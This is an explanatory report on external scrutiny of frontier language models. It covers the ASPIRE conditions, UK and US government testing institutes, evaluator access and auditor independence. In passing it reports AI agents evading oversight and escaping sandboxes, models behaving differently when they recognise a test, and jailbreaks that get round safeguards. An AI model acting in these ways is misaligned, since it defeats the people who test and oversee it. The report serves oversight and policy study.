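# External scrutiny of frontier language models: the six conditions proposed in 2023 and how government testing has met them

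## Why outsiders are asked to examine frontier language models

External scrutiny is the examination of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, by people the company does not employ. The term is used mainly in discussions of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large bodies of text and then follow written instructions to answer questions, write software or do other tasks. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, and they know far more about their models than anyone else does. Outside examiners include government institutes, non-profit testing organisations, universities and private firms.

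*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to work out what such examination needs. It proposed six conditions: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise (ASPIRE). Eight of the ten authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The other two came from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for examining data and models without handing them over, and from Humane Intelligence. They presented the paper at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. They drew the framework from other industries and earlier work on auditing, and ran no tests of their own.

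### The forms scrutiny takes

Anderljung and colleagues use "external scrutiny" to mean research that outsiders do on a system, including evaluations, red-teaming and audits. These activities overlap a good deal in practice.

Evaluation is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. For example, the non-profit ARC Evals tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation" (roughly, whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help). The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described that work when it took ARC Evals on as a partner.

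In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes the case of a staff member of METR, an independent testing organisation, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

An audit needs something to check against, such as the rules in Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term for two jobs: assessing a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and verifying the developer's own claims about safety and security. Both depend on deep access to non-public information.

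Research access is more open-ended, because outsiders choose their own questions and the developer provides the means to answer them. For example, an academic might query several sizes of one model family through the developer's interface to see how ability grows with scale.

The definition of "external" excludes only the developer's employees, so a contractor whom the developer picks, pays and instructs still counts as an outsider. Independence therefore has to be a separate requirement among the six conditions.

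### Governance as an information problem

Anderljung and colleagues say that frontier models might contribute to discrimination, disinformation and election interference, surveillance, cyberattacks, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. They argue that none of these harms is inevitable, because each depends on how people choose to develop, release and use the models. Choosing well takes reliable information, but most people with a stake in these choices work outside the companies that have it. They therefore describe good governance as "in part an information problem".

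"Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs" argues that information from external scrutiny helps three groups. Users who understand a model better can choose more sensibly between products and put pressure on developers. Civil society can use the information to do research and to campaign for policies or standards, and policymakers can use it to write laws that fit the actual risks. The paper draws a comparison with pharmaceuticals, aircraft, finance and nuclear power, and says it is hard to imagine how a society could make any of those dependable without a reliable source of information about them. It describes such information as close to necessary for good governance, but "far from sufficient".

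Three kinds of information matter most to them.

- Capabilities: what the model can do. This bears on which uses suit it and on how far somebody could misuse it.
- Controllability: whether the model reliably acts as its users or developers intend. A model that produces abusive text nobody asked for, or behaves unpredictably in situations unlike its training, scores badly here. This bears on the likelihood of unintended harm.
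- Impacts: what the model does to the world once people use it, for example by worsening disinformation or displacing workers. This bears on whether a company or regulator should add safeguards, or withdraw a model already in use.

Laboratory tests can supply the first two but little of the third, because it depends on how large numbers of people use a model and because third parties hold some of the relevant data. The 2023 paper suggests, for instance, a data-sharing agreement with social media companies to trace AI-generated disinformation, with privacy protections.

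### What outsiders add

Developers already provide some of this information by running extensive tests and publishing part of the results. Anderljung and colleagues agree that developers carry the main responsibility for safety and that their risk assessments are valuable, but argue that policy should not rest on those assessments alone. They give two independent reasons.

One reason is that developers may misrepresent what they know, so outsiders are needed to check their claims. The 2023 paper gives the example of cigarette companies, which it says had data showing that their products were harmful, concealed it, and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years. (The footnote cites a 1996 report in a case against the American Bar Association, apparently by mistake, so the figure rests on the paper alone.) The example supports the point that companies have a motive to keep quiet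 about the dangers of products they profit from. It does not show that any AI developer has done so, and the paper predicts only that developers "will face similar incentive problems".

The other reason is that developers may fail to find what is wrong with their own systems. A company may prefer not to look too hard, but much of the difficulty comes from the technology. A general-purpose model might do, and be used for, an enormous range of things, and researchers still understand little of how these models work inside. The 2023 paper concludes that developers are unlikely to find every important flaw "even if they earnestly tried". Outsiders bring other expertise, perspectives and motives to the search. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, because it doesn't assume bad faith.

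The British government reached a similar position in the same months. The Frontier AI Taskforce warned that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) added that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. It also argued that only a government can run some tests that bear on national security, because they require very sensitive knowledge, for example about weapons. The ASPIRE paper only touches on this argument.

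### What existed in 2023, and the two government bodies

When the paper appeared, outside scrutiny was more often promised than practised. Anderljung and colleagues could point to a British taskforce with £100 million in funding and to the voluntary commitments, including external red-teaming, that 15 leading AI companies had made to the White House. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have required developers to involve "independent experts", and members of the US Congress had made their own proposals. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had begun inviting outsiders to test their models, but none of these developments yet required a company to give outsiders access.

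The British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. A minister told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it. When he arrived in June, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, according to the taskforce, the team had more than fifty years' combined experience.

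The taskforce then became a permanent body. The prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) on 26 October 2023, and a week later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was moving into it (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The institute's functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government said the institute was not a regulator.

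On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile fully with its founding document, which listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the priorities for early evaluations. Of the three kinds of information in the 2023 paper, the new focus covers impacts most narrowly.

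The American body dates from the same week as the British one. On 1 November 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Biden administration said it would create the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and provide places where researchers could test them (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023, *At the Direction of President Biden*).

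Under President Trump the same body has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within NIST, and its job was now to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

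The second change came after the president ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The list of tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches the 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

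### Three points at which scrutiny can act

Anderljung and colleagues want outside scrutiny of a model during development, before release, and after release, and they tie each stage to a decision.

During development, a developer decides whether to train the model, whether to continue or change course during training, and how tightly to guard the model against theft. Outsiders can inform the first decision by studying similar smaller models or the training data to predict what the full model will be able to do. Once training starts, they can test the model at regular intervals. They can also check whether a developer is keeping its public promises. Some companies publish responsible scaling policies, which set out when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until protections improve. Outsiders who test the model during training can judge whether it has become too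 capable for the protections in place.

The 2023 proposal gives two reasons for starting scrutiny this early: safety problems may be easier to fix, and somebody could steal a finished model before its release. Recent incidents provide a third. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that evaded oversight, escaped the sealed environments meant to hold them and reached external computer systems, all before the agents had received meaningful independent scrutiny. Scrutiny that begins only shortly before release comes too late to prevent such harm.

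Before a model is released, outside scrutiny can inform the decision about whether to release it and in what form. Outsiders can pose as malicious users to find out, for instance, how much the model would help someone trying to acquire a biological weapon. They can attack its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. They can also work out what businesses building on the model will need to know about it. Government testing began at this pre-release stage, and most testing arrangements since 2023 concern it.

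After release, the decision is whether to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. Scrutiny has to continue because users have often discovered new abilities in released models, by finding better ways to phrase a request or by connecting the model to other software. A model that looked harmless at release may therefore prove dangerous years later. The paper limits this recommendation to models that people reach through the developer's own interface, where the developer can still change the safeguards or close off access. A developer can't recall a model's files once other people have them.

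### Limits the authors concede

Anderljung and colleagues think outside scrutiny, even when well designed, is unlikely to identify every important risk. They also worry that people will trust it too much, because a model that has passed an outside examination may seem safer than the examination could establish. They leave the detailed choices in any real scheme to others because, they say, these depend on circumstances and politics.

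The UK government also acknowledged in 2023 that its own institute's evaluations might not find the limits of what a system can do, and might not be able to give assurance that safeguards work. For that reason, the institute would not declare any system "safe".

The remaining limit is that scrutiny makes a difference only if it changes important decisions. According to the ASPIRE paper, this may require regulators and the public to have more leverage over developers than they had at the time. Neither government body was given much leverage. The British institute said from the outset that it was not responsible for release decisions, and the American centre works through voluntary agreements. If either finds something alarming before a release, the developer still decides what to do about it, unless some other authority steps in. As late as April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*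 (2026) reported little consensus on how examiners should disclose their results or who should act on them.

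## What examiners need to find problems: access, a searching attitude and expertise

Three of the six ASPIRE conditions determine whether an examination can find problems. External evaluators need to have enough access to see what a model can do, look for faults that nobody listed in advance, and know the subject well enough to recognise a dangerous answer.

### What chat access can and cannot show

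With plain chat access, an evaluator types a prompt and reads the reply, as any customer does. This is the simplest kind of black-box access, which means the evaluator sends inputs and sees only outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and requires no theory of how the system works inside.

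Evaluators can prove that a model has a fault by getting one harmful reply, but they can't rule out faults by collecting harmless replies, because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that the result depends on how evaluators write their prompts. They also cite studies in which black-box methods did not reliably find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on different behaviour).

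### Nine kinds of access, and what each is for

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues list nine kinds of access that evaluators need. Each helps with a question that chat leaves open.

The first is efficient sampling, which means querying the model automatically, many times over, and seeing the probabilities behind its outputs. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

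$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A chat user sees only one draw from these probabilities, which is a poor way to find out how often a model will do something rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who has the probabilities can multiply them along a particular answer to calculate how likely the model is to produce it. Cross-entropy loss and perplexity, two standard measures of how well a model predicts a text, also depend on these probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the text's tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. Lower values mean better predictions.

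Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses, shows what a model could do if someone modified it. Casper and colleagues point to several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A model's refusal in a chat window is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Access to the "base model" lets evaluators see what users would get if the safeguards failed. Anderljung and colleagues use the term for versions of a model without safety measures such as fine-tuning. Strictly, a base model is what the first, general stage of training produces, and it may not follow instructions well. A helpful-only model is usually easier to test because it has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Evaluators can use either through an interface, without holding the model's weights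 (the numbers learned in training).

Model families are sets of related models that differ in a known way, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. Comparing them lets evaluators work out whether a behaviour comes from scale or from a particular stage of training, and predict what the next model will do. The comparison fails if the differences are unclear. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) cites a research team that did not compare OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models because it couldn't tell whether training to follow instructions was the only difference between them. Evaluators also need access to older versions, because they can't repeat a test on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

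Model internals are the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. Evaluators can use them to check whether the model represents information that its answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's opinions. An evaluator with only chat access can test whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently by comparing pairs of answers. Access to the internals also lets the evaluator train a simple program to predict the user's politics from those numbers. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence than the comparison that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics. If it succeeds, the result is inconclusive, because a model might represent the user's politics without using them. These methods were immature when the two papers appeared, as both acknowledge.

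Training data helps examiners explain where a behaviour came from. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager in an interview that they had seen a worrying behaviour but could not tell whether the model had copied it from its data or generalised from something harmless. Examiners can also use the data to check whether the model has already seen the test questions. Anderljung and colleagues think evaluators may not need the data itself if they have a good description of its sources, its composition and how the developer cleaned it.

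Evaluators also need access to all the components of the deployed system. A commercial chatbot usually combines a main model with other software, including classifiers that screen the user's request or the model's answer. When a request fails, a chat user can't tell which part stopped it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) also raise this difficulty in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Evaluators need to know which part stopped the request because a model protected only by a request filter may answer in full once somebody finds wording that the filter misses.

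The last two items lie outside the model. Data from third parties, such as social media companies, concerns what happens after release. Background information covers the training method, the computing power used and the developer's own test results. Evaluators need it to decide where to look and to avoid false conclusions. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human ratings. After publication, credible sources told the researcher that the developer had not, so the explanation no longer held.

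Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety, interviewed 12 researchers, and found that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time. Casper and colleagues argue that sampling alone is insufficient for a rigorous audit. These findings are compatible, since Bucknall and Trager describe what evaluators could usefully do in 2023, while Casper and colleagues address how much confidence the results deserve. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also expected to need more than behavioural tests in future. Lack of access had already shaped their choice of work, and seven of the 12, all academics, said it could decide whether a project went ahead. In the papers reviewed, company researchers used their own firm's models in 26 of 37 cases, while academics had that kind of access in one of 18.

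### A worked example: dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Specialists write 100 questions about laboratory problems that such a person would have to solve, and the evaluator puts them to the public version of the model. It refuses 90, answers 10 and gets 5 right. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

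A model may score 5 out of 100 on a dangerous capability test because it lacks the knowledge, in which case its refusals hide very little, or because its developer trained it to refuse, even though it could answer most of the questions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators can sometimes tell the difference by reading the model's chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. A more direct method is to remove the refusals.

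So the evaluator asks a helpful-only version the same questions, with the classifiers switched off. If that version gets 8 right, the model adds little danger on these questions, whether or not the safeguards hold. If it gets 80 right, nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, and the decision about release depends on how strong they are. The evaluator then has a reason to attack the public version, because a working jailbreak could take a malicious user from 5 correct answers towards 80. The higher score also affects how closely the developer should guard the model's files, since a thief could train the model to stop refusing.

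Neither score is conclusive. The helpful-only score is a lower bound on ability, because better prompts, a search tool or fine-tuning might raise it. Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. But reporting the helpful-only score alone would exaggerate what an ordinary user can get. A model that answers written questions well may also still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work. An evaluator with only the public version can't distinguish between these possibilities.

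### The objection that access leads to theft and leaks

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because much of what helps an evaluator would also help someone trying to steal the model. Anderljung and colleagues warn that wider access can let a model spread irreversibly. Information about a model's size or training methods can also spread, which makes it easier for others to build a similar one.

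This has happened at least once after a developer shared a model with outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give this as their example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the defence think tank RUSI.

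Lesser forms of access can also leak information. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities to recover details of a model's architecture. They add that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its classifiers will learn ways around its safeguards that would be valuable to an attacker. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

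RUSI's contribution is a matrix that rates each kind of access against each kind of security risk. Hurel and colleagues built it from three workshops in late 2025 and consultations, which together involved 39 experts. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are some of the ratings:

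| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with it | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
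| See the training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |

Every kind of access carries risk. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals, including through fine-tuning, the most dangerous. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after the work ends make every other risk worse.

The matrix deserves some caution. The report calls the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Google supported the project, and the matrix leaves out government testers. It also does not show how much risk evaluators add to what customers and employees already pose, which seems an important omission. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a released model, so the "high" in the first row is mostly a risk of having customers. Two of the report's other cases involve non-evaluators: a company suspected of copying OpenAI's models through the ordinary commercial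 interface, and a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

### Structured access as the reply

Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled interface without holding a copy. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes a simple version in which researchers get special logins with deeper access than commercial users have. Bucknall and Trager develop the idea for safety research, aiming for "minimally sufficient access", which means only as much as the research needs. They propose that developers build research interfaces where sufficiently trusted people can see output scores, choose how the model samples, fine-tune it, compare members of a model family and keep using a fixed version after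 a newer one comes out. Developers would also disclose more about each model's size and training.

Casper and colleagues go further and describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets the evaluator run any analysis on the real model but not copy its parameters. (White-box access is full access to a model's inner workings, and grey-box access is anything between that and black-box.) In one design, the evaluator receives a mock model and mock data, develops a test on them with complete freedom, and then submits the test for the developer to run on the real model.

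If an interface is too restrictive, evaluators can work in a secure room at the developer's premises. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites in person. Contracts and law can bar evaluators from disclosing what they learn, as confidentiality rules do for financial auditors. Hurel and colleagues suggest more routine controls, including logs of every session and credentials that expire automatically.

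The reply answers much of the objection. The LLaMA leak is a good reason not to give outsiders copies of a model, but only a weak reason to stop them using one that stays on the developer's servers. Evaluators can sample from a model, fine-tune it and test helpful-only versions through an interface, and OpenAI was already offering customers fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 that way when Casper and colleagues wrote. Giving access to a model's internals is harder, because some intermediate results would let an evaluator reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, and they describe the design of a flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. Structured access also lets the developer decide who gets access, which is a problem for independence, and it doesn't stop a model under test from damaging outside systems.

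### Why fixed tests are not enough

Evaluators with good access can still miss problems if they only work through a checklist. Anderljung and colleagues accept that formulaic tests, such as benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring), are easy to standardise and often informative. But in 2023 there were no good benchmarks for some risks, including biological weapons, and existing benchmarks quickly become too easy as models improve. Fixed tests may also not resemble real use.

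They can also be gamed. The 2023 paper's example is Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. This kind of cheating works when the maker knows the test in advance and the product behaves differently during it, and both can be true of language models. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases could adjust the model's outputs on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place.

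A language model's test results can be misleading even if nobody cheats. Test questions may end up in the training data, so that a good score reflects memory. A model may also respond differently to prompts that look like a test, a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who keep inventing new situations are harder to mislead in any of these ways, but they can still be misled.

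Anderljung and colleagues say that examiners need a searching attitude, which they divide into trying to "break" a model and trying to "stretch" it. To break a model is to make it do something undesirable, such as give instructions it ought to refuse. To stretch it is to find the upper limit of its abilities, for instance by giving it tools and many attempts at a difficult programming task. Safeguards have to stay on while they are being tested, but they can get in the way of measuring ability. A single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, whereas the best performance an evaluator has drawn out shows only that the model can do at least that much. The 2023 paper compares these evaluators to scientists more than to auditors, because they are trying to discover things that no standard yet describes.

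### Protecting and rewarding people who look for faults

People search less boldly if they fear punishment. Anderljung and colleagues worry that fear of liability will push evaluators back towards checklists. They recommend safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith testing. Longpre and colleagues worked out the idea in detail in March 2024.

They complained that the terms of service of leading AI companies banned things safety researchers do, such as jailbreaking a model, and allowed the company to close a researcher's account or sue. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The evidence on how fear of these penalties affects research is weaker. It comes from informal discussions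 among people who had chosen to do this work, so it misses anyone the rules had deterred completely.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting faults. The relevant US laws are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension.

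Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the proposed protection would cover only those who stay within the agreed systems, report faults promptly, avoid harming users and keep details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic both reserved for themselves at the time. No company can waive criminal law, so testing that generates illegal images, for example, would need protection from governments.

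After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to include research on model safety. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, reported that participants at an October 2024 workshop broadly agreed such protections were needed. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said at the workshop that there were no settled rules on whom to tell about a fault in an AI model. Longpre and colleagues wrote about systems already open to the public, and a safe harbour does not give anyone a helpful-only model or access to a system before release. Evaluators who test before release need the same protections in their contracts.

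Anderljung and colleagues suggest an "adversarial audit", in which several independent teams examine the same model and those that expose flaws are paid more. A second team makes the first less likely to miss something through laziness or deference. Software companies already pay outsiders for finding faults through bug bounties, though in early 2024 the AI companies' safe harbours for such work mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Paying by the fault also favours faults that are quick to find and easy to prove. It gives examiners little reason to spend weeks measuring an ability that may turn out to be modest, so finding the limits of what a model can do probably needs ordinary funding.

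Anderljung and colleagues' remaining proposal is that standards should specify what evaluators look for, such as particular dangerous capabilities, and leave the choice of method open. This lets methods improve and makes it harder for developers to prepare for the tests. But it also makes results from different teams harder to compare, so some fixed tests are still useful alongside the open-ended work.

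### Why no single team knows enough

A frontier model will attempt questions on medicine, law, chemistry and computer security in dozens of languages, and no single team of evaluators can judge all the answers. Anderljung and colleagues therefore ask for evaluators from a range of disciplines, institutions, cultures and languages. Longpre and colleagues report that, after release, outside researchers found vulnerabilities involving languages with little training data. A team that tested only in English would have missed them. Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's internal red team, told the 2024 workshop that her team brought in outside experts on particular kinds of harm for similar reasons.

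Even a narrow test needs several kinds of knowledge. In the biology example, specialists have to write the questions and judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory. Getting the best performance out of a language model is a separate skill, which they may not have. Somebody also has to keep the questions and answers secure. Hurel and colleagues find that AI evaluators have too little contact with cybersecurity professionals, who have decades of experience in controlling access to sensitive systems.

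Some of the necessary expertise is hard to hire. According to the 2023 paper, a team assessing biological risks probably needs people who have worked against the spread of biological weapons and who understand what harm different pathogens can do. Only a few government bodies may have such people. States restrict this knowledge because it is dangerous, so a private evaluator can't simply hire people who have it. This supports the British government's case for running some tests itself. But a government that tests with secret knowledge can't publish the questions, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

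A government with weapons experts may still lack the expertise to test AI. The British taskforce had to recruit nearly all its AI researchers from outside government. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend public money to train evaluators outside the companies, as well as government experts for tests that bear on national security.

### Questions to ask of a testing arrangement

Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Readers can check published test reports, contracts and developers' terms of service for answers to the following questions.

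On access:

- Which of the nine kinds of access did the evaluators have, and did they test the version that the developer released or an earlier one?
- Could they use a helpful-only model and switch off the classifiers, or did they see only the protected product?
- Could they fine-tune the model, see its output probabilities or inspect its internals?
- Did the developer share its own test results and explain how the safeguards work?

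On searching attitude:

- Could the evaluators change their tests in response to what they found, or did they run a list fixed in advance?
- Did they attack the safeguards and also try to draw out the model's greatest abilities?
- Did they report anything that the developer had not already known?
- What protected them from suspension or legal action, and did anyone reward them for finding faults?

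On expertise:

- Who wrote the questions and judged the answers, and had they worked in the field concerned?
- Did the team include people skilled at elicitation?
- Did more than one team take part, and which languages and subjects did they cover between them?
- Where the relevant knowledge is secret, did a government body that holds it take part in the test?

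## What keeps the examination honest and adequate: independence, proportionality and resources

Evaluators who have good access, search hard and know their subject can still produce a misleading report. The developer may have picked them because they were lenient last time, asked for a light test of a dangerous model, or given them only a week. The other three ASPIRE conditions (independence, proportionality and resources) address these failures.

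### Four decisions the developer must partly give up

The 2023 paper takes its account of independence from *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws on other industries' experience of audits to discuss auditing algorithms that screen job applicants, target advertisements or guide the police. It compares 13 audit schemes, mostly American, which cover nursing homes, children's products, organic food and company accounts, among other things. In some schemes a regulator sends its own inspectors, while in others the inspected company picks and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues conclude that if the company also controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens after the audit, an outside audit may be no different in practice from the company checking itself.

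Anderljung and colleagues turned this into a test of four decisions. The developer must give up some control over each of them:

- Selection and pay: who examines the model, and who pays them.
- Scope and methods: which questions the examiners try to answer, and how.
- Access: which examiners get to use which versions and information. Whoever decides this has "de-facto veto power" over the whole examination.
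- Results: whom the examiners may tell, and in what form.

The test requires "some control", which allows reasonable requests. For example, a developer could ask for a report to leave out trade secrets or details that would help somebody build a weapon, as long as the developer can't remove the conclusion.

The best evidence concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the inspected firm paid them. Drivers who can choose who inspects their cars tend to choose lenient inspectors, and are less likely to return to a testing station that failed them. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. The evidence on making auditors rotate is mixed, though, because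 an auditor who keeps moving never gets to know one company well. This drawback is probably serious in AI, where evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems fit together.

Both papers use Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. Raji and colleagues report that many people think these double fees, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Anderljung and colleagues also blame formulaic auditing standards and an oversight committee that lacked expertise and resources. Enron is therefore a good example of several ASPIRE failures at once, but we can't tell from it how much independence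 alone would have achieved.

### How one decision can defeat the other three

The invented model from the biology example has a public version that refuses most of the 100 laboratory questions and gets 5 right, and a helpful-only version that gets 80 right. A good examination would report that the model is dangerous if its safeguards fail. In this example, the developer keeps control of one decision and hands the other three to a public body.

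A developer that selects and pays its examiners can hire whichever of five qualified teams puts the least effort into elicitation. That team may have full access, choose its own methods, publish everything and honestly report the 30 correct answers it got from the helpful-only model, but a more thorough team might have gotten more. The other four teams then have a reason to put less effort into elicitation if they want future contracts.

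A developer that controls the scope and methods of an examination can exclude biology from it, even if the developer doesn't hire the evaluators or hide any findings. The evaluators could then publish a thorough report on computer security, and a careless reader could take it to mean that the model is safe overall.

If the developer keeps control over access, it can offer examiners only the public version of the model. Independent specialists could then ask the right questions, get 5 correct answers, and be unable to tell whether the other answers are missing because the model lacks the knowledge or because it refused.

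If the developer keeps control of the results, the evaluators can tell only the developer about the 80 correct answers they find. The public body learns just that a test took place.

Control over auditors' pay biases their findings gradually, whereas control over their access or results can immediately make the other safeguards worthless. This argument rests more on logic than on evidence. Raji and colleagues reviewed studies of each feature separately and acknowledge that the features may interact. For example, access may help only when the auditors are also independent.

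Companies often control several decisions about their own audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue controlled the scope and that the auditors reviewed the documentation of just one assessment, without evaluating the data or models. Anyone who wanted to see the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, helped its auditors frame the questions in what they called a "cooperative audit".

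Raji and colleagues would rather have a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors, or a central fund pay them. They also want a register with a summary of every audit, so that a company can't hide an unfavourable one. The register wouldn't have to disclose everything. The American audit board, for instance, doesn't publish defects that an audit firm corrects within 12 months. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to fix faults quickly, but the period would have to be much shorter because a model can do a lot of harm in 12 months. Anderljung and colleagues suggest standard contracts, which would cut paperwork, and limits on the confidentiality terms that companies can impose.

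### Is a government tester independent by nature?

A government institute easily meets one part of the independence condition, because the developer neither appoints nor pays its staff. The other parts depend on the terms of each arrangement. If testing is voluntary, the developer still controls access and can use that control to negotiate over scope and publication. A government evaluator with no legal right of access to a model may therefore be less independent of the developer than a private auditor who has that right.

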